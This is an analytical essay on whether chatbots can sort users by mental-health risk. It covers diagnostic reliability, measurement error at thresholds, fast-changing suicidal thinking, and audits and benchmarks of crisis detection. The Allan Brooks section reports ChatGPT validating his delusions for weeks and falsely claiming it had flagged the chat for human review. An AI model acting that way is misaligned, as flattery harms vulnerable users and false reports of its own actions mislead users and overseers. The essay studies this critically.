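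The general factor of psychopathology, or p, is at the top of the hierarchy. People with one mental disorder are more likely than others to have a second, and p is a single score for this overall tendency. *The p factor* (2014) named it after g, the general factor in intelligence research, and reported that people with higher p scores had more impaired lives and worse developmental histories. A later review by some of the same researchers, *All for One and One for All* (2018), argued that this one dimension can measure how liable a person is to mental disorder, how persistent their disorders are and how severe their symptoms are.

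A single severity score would suit a company that wants a single cut-off, but it isn't clear what p, the general factor of psychopathology, measures. *The general factor of psychopathology* (2020) concludes that p most plausibly measures impairment, or how badly a person's symptoms interfere with their life. Symptoms might also cause one another, as when worry ruins sleep and lost sleep makes the worry worse. This could produce a general factor without a common cause. Watts, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *A critical evaluation of the p-factor literature*, warn against treating the statistical factor as an explanation of the disorders.

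The type of problem a chatbot user has can matter as much as its severity. A man with crippling panic attacks and a woman convinced that her neighbours broadcast her thoughts might have similar p scores, but a chatbot that agrees with everything its user writes is probably more dangerous for her than for him.

### Psychotic experiences without a diagnosis

Hearing voices and holding delusional beliefs, like sadness and worry, do not sharply separate the ill from the well. About 7% of people report such experiences, according to *Health Conditions and Psychotic Experiences*, and most of them never develop a psychotic disorder. The paper cites a survey of 31,261 adults in 18 countries. Of those who had ever had a psychotic experience, 32% had had only one and another 32% had had two to five. *Schizophrenia, Not a Psychotic Disorder* similarly reports that 5% to 8% of people have psychotic experiences,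 while 3% are diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

Many researchers conclude that psychosis lies on a continuum across the whole population. The surveys fit this view but do not prove it. Some people may misunderstand the questions, and a small, distinct group of ill people could be hidden among the larger number who have had only a minor experience, such as once hearing their name called in an empty room. The taxometric evidence is also less decisive than it is for depression, because although the meta-analysis's average for psychotic disorders favoured a dimension, the margin of error included 0.5, which favours neither a dimension nor a category.

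Whichever view is right, a company that wanted to protect people prone to delusions would have trouble deciding which users to put under stricter rules. If it went by diagnosis, it would leave out more than half of the people who report psychotic experiences. If it counted any such experience, it would include roughly one adult in fourteen, many of them because of something that happened once. This larger group is also at some risk, since psychotic experiences are associated with suicidal thoughts, disability and earlier death.

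### When two clinicians see the same patient

If mental disorders had clear boundaries, two competent clinicians who interviewed the same patient should usually agree on whether the patient had a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association tested how well clinicians agreed before it published the fifth edition of its manual, DSM-5, in 2013. At 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions. Neither knew of any earlier diagnosis, and both used their ordinary interview methods, followed by a computerised checklist of symptoms.

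*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) measures agreement on diagnoses with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The paper reports usable results for 23 diagnoses. By the researchers' own standards, agreement was very good for five, good for nine, questionable for six and unacceptable for three.

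| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

If two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one makes the diagnosis, the other agrees only about half the time. With a kappa of 0.67, the other would agree about 77% of the time. Kappa for depression also varied by site, from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles.

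David Kupfer, who led the work on DSM-5, offered two explanations in Psychiatric News (2012). Many of the patients had several disorders at once, and symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so a patient's symptoms could change between interviews. The trials were also a harder test than earlier ones, in which researchers often picked clear-cut cases or had both clinicians watch the same recorded interview.

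More structured interviews make diagnoses more consistent, but they still leave a good deal of disagreement. Weiyi Xie and colleagues combined 46 studies in which people took the same standardized interview twice, and found an average kappa of 0.69, much better than 0.28, as reported in HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026).

The level of agreement between clinicians does not prove whether a disorder is a real category or a matter of degree. Clinicians can disagree about a real category if they measure it badly, and they can agree about a cut-off on a continuum, just as two people with good tape measures will agree about who is over six feet tall. Clinicians agreed well about post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, although it belongs to an area where the taxometric evidence clearly favours dimensions.

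But disagreement matters a great deal when many patients are close to the diagnostic cut-off. The DSM requires at least five of nine listed symptoms for major depression. A patient who describes five symptoms on Monday and four on Thursday loses her diagnosis even though she has hardly changed.

### What happens near a cut

A worked example with illustrative figures shows how many people a small measurement error can put on the wrong side of a cut-off. A company measures the severity of depression in 10,000 users and wants to find the most severe 5%, or 500 people. Severity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The test has a reliability of 0.8, which is respectable for a questionnaire. At that level, 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, and the other 20% comes from chance, such as a bad night or a misread question.

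Let *T* be a person's true severity and *X* their test score, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, and the score can be written as

*X* = 0.89*T* + 0.45*E*

where *E* is random error on the same scale. The top 5% begins at 1.645 on both scales. The company therefore flags everybody with an *X* above 1.645, when it really wants everybody with a *T* above 1.645.

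Of the 500 people who are truly above the cut, only about 63%, or 315, score above it, so the test misses 185. Since it flags 500 people in total, it also flags 185 who are truly below the cut. A better test, with a reliability of 0.9, would still find only about 74% of the people who are truly above the cut.

About four in five of these errors, counting both people missed and people wrongly flagged, involve someone within half a standard deviation of the cut. Someone with a true severity of 3, far above the cut, has a 99% chance of being flagged, while someone at 1.8, just above it, has a 47% chance.

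Severity is continuous, so some people will fall just on either side of any cut-off the company chooses, and measurement error can put them in the wrong group. If a wide gap separated the most severe 5% from everyone else, the same amount of error would rarely misclassify anyone.

Most of the people the test misses are only slightly more depressed than the company's limit. But because the gate is binary, two users with almost the same symptoms could get very different chatbots, and which of them got the stricter one would often depend on chance.

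The example also favors the company by assuming that the test measures the right thing and that nobody's severity changes afterward. The next section shows how quickly suicide risk can change.

### Thresholds without boundaries

The lack of a natural cut-off does not by itself mean that companies should not sort users by mental health. Blood pressure is also continuous, and doctors use thresholds to decide when to treat it. McGorry and colleagues note that high blood pressure is commonly defined as a systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) of at least 140. Nothing special happens in the arteries at 140. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold to 130, which meant that millions more Americans were classed as having high blood pressure.

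Doctors can defend such a threshold because trials show how many strokes and heart attacks the drugs prevent in people above it, and doctors can weigh this against the side effects. If better drugs come along, they can move the threshold.

In 2003, Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky distinguished the validity of a psychiatric diagnosis from its usefulness. They consider a diagnosis defined by symptoms valid if it has a natural boundary, with few borderline cases. It is useful if it helps a clinician predict how a patient will fare or which treatment will work. Most psychiatric diagnoses are probably useful without being valid in this sense. Similarly, Toffalini and colleagues accept that ADHD has no natural boundary, but think that a child's impairment and the likely benefit of support can still justify a practical threshold.

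A chatbot company could use this argument, but it would need the same kind of evidence. It would have to show that people just above its threshold do better under the strict rules than under the ordinary ones, and that this benefit outweighs the harm to people flagged by mistake. Pointing out that some users are mentally ill and others are not would not be enough. The company has to define Altman's "users who had no mental health problems" itself, because there is no natural boundary to discover, and its definition should depend on how it plans to treat the people on each side.

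The comparison with blood pressure has limits. A nurse can measure blood pressure directly, three times in ten minutes, while a chatbot has to infer a user's risk from whatever they type. Doctors also tell patients their readings, and a patient who disagrees with one can ask for another.

Different actions can also have different thresholds. McGorry and colleagues recommend several thresholds on the same scale, with more intensive care at each higher one. To show the problem with a single threshold, they describe Robin, an invented 14-year-old whose anxiety is too mild for any DSM diagnosis and who therefore cannot get help from local services. By the last year of high school, Robin has stopped going to classes and withdrawn from friends and family.

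They also suggest that researchers could choose the cut-offs by trying several thresholds on the same group of people and comparing how well each one predicts important outcomes. For each threshold, researchers would also work out how many people must receive a treatment for one to benefit. A cheap and harmless measure can be worthwhile even if that number is large, but a risky one is worthwhile only if the number is much smaller.

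The invented company with 10,000 users could do something similar. The table gives approximate results for keeping the same test but moving the cut-off. The aim is still to find the 500 most severely depressed users.

| Users flagged | Truly among the 500 | Share of flags that are right | Share of the 500 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (1,000) | 425 | 43% | 85% |
| Top 5% (500) | 315 | 63% | 63% |
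| Top 1% (100) | 93 | 93% | 19% |

The best row depends on the purpose. If the company only wants the chatbot to ask how someone is feeling, it can use the lowest cut, which finds 85% of the right people and means only one unnecessary question for those flagged by mistake. If it wants to alert a relative, it might prefer the highest cut, where few of the flags are wrong, although it would have to rely on milder measures for the 407 people this cut leaves out.

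Joan's conversation scored 0.78, and her chatbot's only threshold was 0.70. With several thresholds, 0.78 might be high enough for the chatbot to ask whether she is thinking about suicide, but too low for anyone to contact her sister.

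## How risk changes within days and within a conversation

The invented company with 10,000 users measured everybody once and assumed nobody changed afterwards. A measurement of suicidal thoughts can be out of date within hours.

### From one hour to the next

Researchers used to ask people about suicidal thoughts at intervals of months or years. Smartphones let them ask several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) used it with two groups at high risk. The first was 54 adults from online forums who had attempted suicide in the past year. For 28 days, their phones prompted them four times a day, at random intervals of four to eight hours, to rate how much they wanted to kill themselves, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist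 the urge. The second group was 36 patients on a psychiatric ward in Boston, who answered the same questions until they went home.

In the two groups, 29% and 28% of ratings differed from the person's next rating by at least one standard deviation (the typical distance of that person's ratings from their own average). Almost everyone had at least one change this large. Kleiman and colleagues found no steady rise or fall between morning and night.

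The jumps were less common than they would have been if each rating were a random draw from a bell curve, unrelated to the one before. In that case, about 48% of ratings would differ by that much, so people's suicidal thoughts did carry over to some extent from one prompt to the next. Some of the jumps must also be measurement error, since people are not perfectly consistent when they rate themselves on a phone.

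Hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden also changed within hours, and they tended to be strong when suicidal thoughts were strong. But once Kleiman and colleagues accounted for a person's current suicidal thoughts, none of these feelings predicted suicidal thoughts at the next prompt. Joan's remark that her sister would be better off without the worry may therefore help a good deal in judging how strong her suicidal thoughts are tonight, but help little in predicting them for tomorrow afternoon.

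Other researchers have found similar changes. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a 2022 review by Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, covered 45 articles from 23 studies of this kind. In *The Short-Term Course of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Individuals Seeking Psychiatric Treatment*, patients rated their thoughts of hurting themselves without wanting to die. Even when the surveys were less than two hours apart, about 23% of ratings differed by a standard deviation or more.

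To find out how long severe suicidal thinking lasts, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, the participants got five surveys a day, and on some days they also got bursts of six surveys in an hour, ten minutes apart. They completed 20,255 surveys in all. The researchers divided ratings of the desire to die and the intention to act on it into low, mild and severe, and estimated that a severe spell of either lasted about three hours on average.

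That estimate depends heavily on how often the researchers asked. The average severe spell of desire seemed to last 9.5 hours when they used only the surveys more than 90 minutes apart, and 1.4 hours when they used only the closer ones. Six of the 31 people who ever reported high intent did so only in the ten-minute surveys. A chatbot company has a much patchier record, because it gets a reading only when the user writes.

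Coppersmith and colleagues did not track suicidal behaviour, so it isn't clear which of these short peaks are dangerous. The participants also differed widely. Fifteen never reported any intent, although everyone in the study had recently thought about suicide.

### People who say no

A chatbot that is unsure about a user can ask, as Joan's does, but many people who are thinking about suicide deny it. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the previous week or month, as had about 30% of those who attempted suicide.

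In one study, nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Some may have been telling the truth by then, since suicidal thoughts can pass quickly. Obegi puts more weight on patients' fear that a clinician will shame them, think they want attention or send them to hospital.

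If that is right, people may well be more honest with a chatbot than with a nurse. But a company that attaches consequences to the answer gives users a new reason to lie. Someone who knows that "yes" will bring stricter rules or a message to her sister may start saying "no" to the chatbot too.

Over longer periods, the absence of a warning is even less reassuring. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Expressed thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% for later suicide, so clinicians and researchers had recorded no such thoughts for about six in ten of the people who died. Sensitivity was only 22% outside psychiatric settings, where people are presumably more like ordinary chatbot users. The results varied widely between studies, and many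 studies followed people for years, so a good number of those who said no were probably not suicidal when asked.

### How fast a label goes stale

A simple model makes it possible to estimate how long a risk label stays useful. Suppose that every user is either in crisis or clear. Clear users enter a crisis at a daily rate λ, and users in crisis recover at a daily rate μ. The share of users in crisis then settles at π = λ/(λ + μ), which is the base rate. For a user who is clear today, the chance of being in crisis *t* days from now is

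P(crisis at t | clear now) = π(1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t))

For a user who is not in crisis today, the chance of being in crisis *t* days later starts at zero and climbs towards π, the average risk. For a user who is in crisis today, the chance is π + (1 − π)e^(−(λ+μ)t), which starts at 1 and falls towards π. In the long run both users have the same risk, so the label no longer helps predict which of them will be in crisis.

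Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis at any moment, that a crisis lasts five days on average, and that the company's detector is perfect on the day it labels everybody. Then μ is 0.2 and λ is about 0.0003.

| Days since the label | Risk of a "clear" user, compared with the average | Chance that a flagged user is in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 3 | 45% | 55% |
| 7 | 75% | 25% |
| 14 | 94% | 6% |
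| 30 | over 99% | 0.4% |

The company has a million users and correctly flags the 1,500 who are in crisis on the first day. A week later, 1,500 people are again in crisis, but only about 370 of them have a flag. The other 1,130 or so were not in crisis when the company checked, so labels that were all correct on the first day now miss three out of four people in crisis.

How quickly a label goes out of date depends almost entirely on how long a crisis lasts, and five days is only an assumption. If the company cares about the severe spells that Coppersmith and colleagues measured, which averaged three hours, half of the flagged users would be out of danger in about two hours. If it cares about a bad month with many such spells, a label would stay accurate much longer. So a company has to decide what a tier should detect before deciding how often to check.

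The model has a serious flaw, because it treats all users as alike apart from their current state, when real people also differ in lasting ways. In the two groups that Kleiman and colleagues studied, stable differences between people accounted for 53% and 67% of the variation in suicidal thoughts, and changes within a person accounted for the rest. Hallensleben and colleagues found something similar in *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?*, where changes within a person accounted for 25% of the variation in passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead, and 36% in active ones.

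Medical records also suggest that a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts matters. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied 157 patients who died by suicide and found that most had such a history on file. The study included only people who died, so it can't show how much more common this history was among them than among similar patients who lived.

A second illustration adds lasting differences between users to the model. Suppose that 5% of users are prone to crises and account for half of them, that crises last equally long for everyone, and that the base rate is still 0.15%. Someone the company flags today then has an even chance of belonging to the prone group. Two months later, that person's risk is back at the average under the simple model, but about 0.8%, or five times the average, under the new one. Even then, the chance that the person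 is not in crisis is more than 99%.

The company labels nearly everybody "clear", so a user with that label has almost exactly the average risk two months later. An old "clear" label is therefore hardly evidence of anything, whereas an old flag is weak evidence that somebody needs care.

### Harm that builds up

A chatbot may itself change a user's risk, as can outside events such as a lost job or a sleepless week. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that mental-health harm from chatbots often builds up over a long exchange and rarely appears at a single tipping point. They are clinicians and researchers who have seen a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Some users come to harm even though the chatbot never writes anything obviously unsafe. They stop sleeping, see less of other people and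 think about little except the chatbot.

According to Morrin and colleagues, companies typically score a chatbot's reply to one message, or its last reply in a scripted conversation of about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. They compare this to an alcohol programme that only looks for people who already have jaundice. Longer tests can give different results. When OpenAI ran 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, although the October version was steadier. Researchers have also simulated conversations in which the risk rose from turn to turn.

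Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to score the whole dialogue, including the turn at which warning signs first appear and whether the chatbot keeps offering help afterwards. They also want researchers to study the person, because two people can type similar words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. After a conversation, researchers could ask how certain the user now feels, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to keep chatting. They could later find out how the user slept.

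The evidence for the argument in Morrin and colleagues' article is still thin. Much of it comes from cases that reached the news or the courts, and nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. Surveys link heavy chatbot use with poor mental health, but people who are becoming manic or depressed may start to use chatbots more. Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* covers a study of 19 real transcripts in which chatbots amplified users' distorted beliefs. Transcripts like these can show how a spiral develops, but not how common spirals are. Morrin and colleagues accept this, and propose that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate their transcripts, ideally linked to their health records.

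If they are even partly right, a binary gate may make some users ill by applying looser rules to those who seem well. Better detection won't solve this, because by the time such a user crosses the threshold, the chatbot has already been harming them for days or weeks.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, fell into a spiral with ChatGPT in May 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The spiral lasted about three weeks, with more than 300 hours of conversation, and he got out of it with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

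Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. It is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that ChatGPT told Brooks he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to warn the National Security Agency. ChatGPT also treated signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that Brooks could not die.

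When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was doing so, and later that the case was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to start a human review and could not see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the severe psychological effect on him, which is about as clear a signal of harm as a company can get. They replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. Brooks later sued OpenAI in Los Angeles (Tech Justice Law Project, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

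Adler also checked whether software could have caught the problem earlier. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations, though OpenAI had not committed to using them in practice, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler applied some of them to a sample of 200 messages. They rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and, Futurism reported, more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

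These classifiers flagged what the chatbot wrote, so OpenAI could have used them without deciding whether Brooks was ill. A gate based on his mental health would probably have let him through. He had no diagnosis to disclose, and because he thought he had made a great discovery, he had no reason to tell the chatbot he was in distress. He also wrote little that a self-harm detector would have flagged. His hours of use were a better clue, since 300 hours in three weeks is about 14 hours a day.

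However, Adler's figures come from one disastrous conversation and include no comparison with ordinary ones. If ChatGPT was agreeing with everybody that spring, the same classifiers would also have flagged many harmless chats about wedding speeches and business plans. The flags would then have been good evidence that the chatbot needed fixing, but of little use for identifying users in trouble. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI could detect the excessive validation but had not connected the signal to the rest of its safety work. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

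### What memory adds

To notice a slow change, a company has to keep some record of what came before, which is the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread over several conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations. It did not publish the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The second would leave far fewer people without a safe reply. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

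OpenAI had limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a user like Brooks, who believed he was saving the world, might never have had a summary. However, OpenAI had worked separately on ChatGPT's replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania.

A chatbot's ordinary memory can make a spiral worse. If it remembers a user's secret formula, for example, it can resume the delusion each morning. Morrin and colleagues suggest looking for a sequence in which the chatbot recalls something personal, then validates it, then escalates. Adler recommends nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones, which should help. But a new chat also hides earlier warning signs unless the company stores them separately, as OpenAI does with its summaries.

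A stored warning can also mislead. The crisis may have ended, as it would have for about three quarters of flagged users after a week in the first illustration, or the warning may have been wrong from the start. OpenAI's evaluations gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for errors, and an error can affect every later chat that uses the summary. Making warnings expire would be a partial remedy.

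Suppose Joan really was only going into hospital for a routine operation. A summary might accurately record that she felt like a burden and asked for a note about the house papers. Ten days later she asks for help with a thank-you card to her sister, and the chatbot, with the summary in its input, gives her the crisis line again. She would probably find that irritating. It would be worse if she had been planning her death and had made up the operation. The summary might then record her explanation as a reason not to worry.

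## How well software recognises risk in conversations

Researchers usually use invented conversations to test how chatbots handle mental-health risk. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the company was partly evaluating its own product. Half the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December, and all came from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

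Ash has two safeguards. Slingshot AI trained the model that writes the replies to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to offer crisis resources, such as the American 988 lifeline. The second safeguard is a classifier that checks the user's messages but not the first model's replies. A fast program flags anything that might indicate risk, and a slower language model checks the flag. If the language model confirms the risk, a banner with crisis resources appears, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

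The researchers added a third detector, a language model they called the judge, to look for cases that the layers had missed. The judge assessed each conversation four times, and clinicians read the conversations that it had flagged and the safety classifier had not. In September, one flag was enough to send a conversation for review. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four.

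| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| The safety classifier also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Neither layer gave crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The safety classifier missed 80 conversations that did involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of them, the first layer offered crisis resources anyway. The other three, all of which the audit counts as failures, concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had typed only an ambiguous abbreviation near the end of the chat. Another promised Ash they would contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning any resources, and the user left feedback that the urge had gone.

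The clinicians did not read the 456 conversations that the classifier caught, so nobody knows how many were true cases. If all of them were, the classifier found 456 of the 536 true cases among the judge's flags, or 85%. That share would be lower if some were false alarms, so the classifier alone would have missed at least 15% of these cases.

This part of the audit could not find cases that the judge had missed, so the researchers drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random. Clinicians reviewed them without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and cleared 589 of the other 594, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

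These two percentages describe the judge that the researchers ran afterwards, not the classifier that was protecting Ash's users at the time.

### A share of what?

From the same 600 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails to offer resources to somebody at risk in at most 0.50% of conversations. They use the rule of three, a shortcut for samples that contain no failures. If a fraction *p* of all conversations were failures, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations would be

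(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The upper limit on *p* is therefore 3/*n*, and 3/600 is 0.50%.

The limit is a share of all conversations, and only 1% of the conversations in the sample involved risk. If failures made up 0.50% of all conversations, Ash would be failing half of the people who needed help. A chatbot that never offered a crisis line would have a failure rate of only 1% on this measure.

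Sensitivity uses the right denominator, the true cases, but there were only six of them. The judge caught all six, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity of 54% to 100%. The lower limit is 54% because a detector with that sensitivity would catch six cases in a row about one time in forty (0.54⁶ is about 0.025), the conventional cutoff for each end of a 95% interval. The same interval applies to Ash's own result of six out of six.

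The three known failures also look very different depending on the denominator.

| The three failures as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 conversations that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed cases that the safety classifier missed | 3.75% |

All three percentages are correct, and the paper's abstract gives the middle one. But the 800 include at least 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. The share of people at risk who were offered nothing is a more useful figure. Between 80 and 536 of the conversations the judge flagged were true cases, depending on how many of the 456 flagged by the classifier were true cases, so this share is between 0.6% and 3.75%. That range excludes anyone at risk whom the judge did not flag.

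Better evidence would take a lot of clinicians' time. By the rule of three, a detector has to catch about 60 true cases without a miss before its makers can claim a sensitivity of at least 95%. At Ash's base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find that many cases, and far more for a general chatbot, where crises are rarer.

### Severe and moderate risk

A single sensitivity figure can also hide which cases a detector misses. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) reports results by severity. Psychology experts labelled social-media posts for level of risk, and GPT-4o turned each post into a ten-round conversation between a user and a supporter. Eight programs, six of them large language models, then classified 150 of these conversations. Four of the language models found every severe case, while DeepSeek-V3 found 87.5% and GPT-3.5 found 75%.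 The six models missed between 43.5% and 78.3% of moderate cases.

Judging from the percentages, the test included only about eight severe cases and 23 moderate ones, so each severe case changed the score for that group by 12.5 percentage points. The scoring also seems to count a moderate case as missed if the model gave it any other label, including "severe". That mistake wouldn't matter to a company with a binary gate, because the user would still get the strict rules.

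The other two programs were smaller, older kinds of language model that the researchers had trained on the labelled conversations. They found 83% and 91% of the moderate cases but none of the severe ones. Their overall accuracy on risk level was still 68%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. A company that chose its detector by overall accuracy would therefore have chosen one that missed every severe case, since those cases made up only 4.5% of the data and missing them barely affected the average.

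All of these models are now old. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 newer and older models in 125 configurations, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each configuration talked for up to 20 turns with each of 200 simulated patients. Some patients had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, misused drugs or alcohol, or lived with domestic violence. Some had several of these problems, which could emerge gradually, and others had none.

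The configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk. Their average overall score differed little by severity, at 96.8 for low-severity cases and 96.4 for imminent ones. These scores show no sign of the trouble the older models had with milder cases.

Scores were lower for exploring the risk, which means asking how immediate it is, what has happened before and what might keep the person safe. The average was 79.9, and the worst configuration scored 22.1. Sorting depends heavily on the answers to these questions. If Joan's chatbot recognises the risk in her remark about her sister but never asks whether she has a plan, it doesn't learn how serious that risk is. Giving models more time to reason did not help on average, and the combined score for judging and exploring risk fell in 21 of 30 matched comparisons.

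The score of 99.8 is a mark on a clinical checklist, given by GPT-4o after the researchers had calibrated its scoring against clinicians' ratings. It does not mean that the models would catch 99.8% of crises in real conversations. Vowels and colleagues checked that their simulated patients wrote like real people by comparing them with 50 real conversations with another chatbot. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded users at risk, so the check covered only simulated patients without risk. It remains unclear whether the simulated suicidal patients write as suicidal people do.

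### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Models scored lower in a test with stricter criteria. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, used 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. For each conversation, a model drafted a checklist for a good reply and a clinician revised it. Three language models then graded the replies of 25 models. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the user's distress, the best met 93.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%.

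The models met every criterion for recognising risk in about two thirds of the conversations. In 35.3% of these, the model still failed to do at least one thing the clinicians wanted it to do about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service.

An estimated 2% of recognised crises got no referral to human help. About a third of the conversations in which a crisis was recognised had something missing, and the researchers examined 200 of these. They found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service, while 5.5% offered nothing. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice.

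Better detection would not fix many of these failures. For criteria that a model had failed, Rein and colleagues showed it two unlabelled replies, its own and one that met the criterion, and asked which was better. They then repeated the test with the criterion shown. In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion but did not rate it as the better message. For advice about resources, the models often gave written reasons for leaving it out. The test could not settle whether those reasons were clinically sound.

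One model's replies were blank in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. They were blank in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user's distress escalated, but in only 0.8% of those in which the user was planning suicide. A company that used this filter to identify users in danger would be sorting them mainly by how agitated they sounded.

It is also hard to judge from a chatbot's reply whether it has recognised a risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message revealed one risk factor. In the first turn, the estimated chance that the model would explicitly acknowledge the risk was 85% for past self-injury and 27% for past suicidal thoughts.

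The model evidently detected disclosures of past suicidal thoughts, although these figures make it seem to have overlooked most mentions of suicidal thoughts. The odds that it would name a specific source of help were about 27 times as high after a message about past suicidal thoughts as after one about hopelessness. It was more likely to respond with a phone number than with a sentence about the risk.

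Clinicians disagree about whether a reply that acts on a user's distress without naming it counts as recognition. In DistressBench, they gave the same verdict on 75.1% of the recognition criteria, the lowest agreement of the seven areas on the checklist. The instructions had not settled whether a reply must name the distress. Subtle messages were not the cause of the disagreement, since agreement was slightly lower when the user had stated the distress openly.

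### Hints, stories and unfamiliar users

Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, the newest from July 2026. The newer versions responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes had trouble with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks despite clear signs of distress. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models often fail to detect these signs.

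Judging the risk in Joan's note about the house papers and the cat is a task of this kind. So is judging the risk in a short story about a suicide, because a contented novelist and somebody using a character to describe their own plans may write the same words.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of chatbots on suicide risk and eating disorders by Mpathic, a company that works for AI developers. The chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, and all of them did worse on eating disorders, where the warning signs may look like dieting, discipline or fitness. Eating disorders are easy to miss because many healthy people also ask for things like stricter meal plans.

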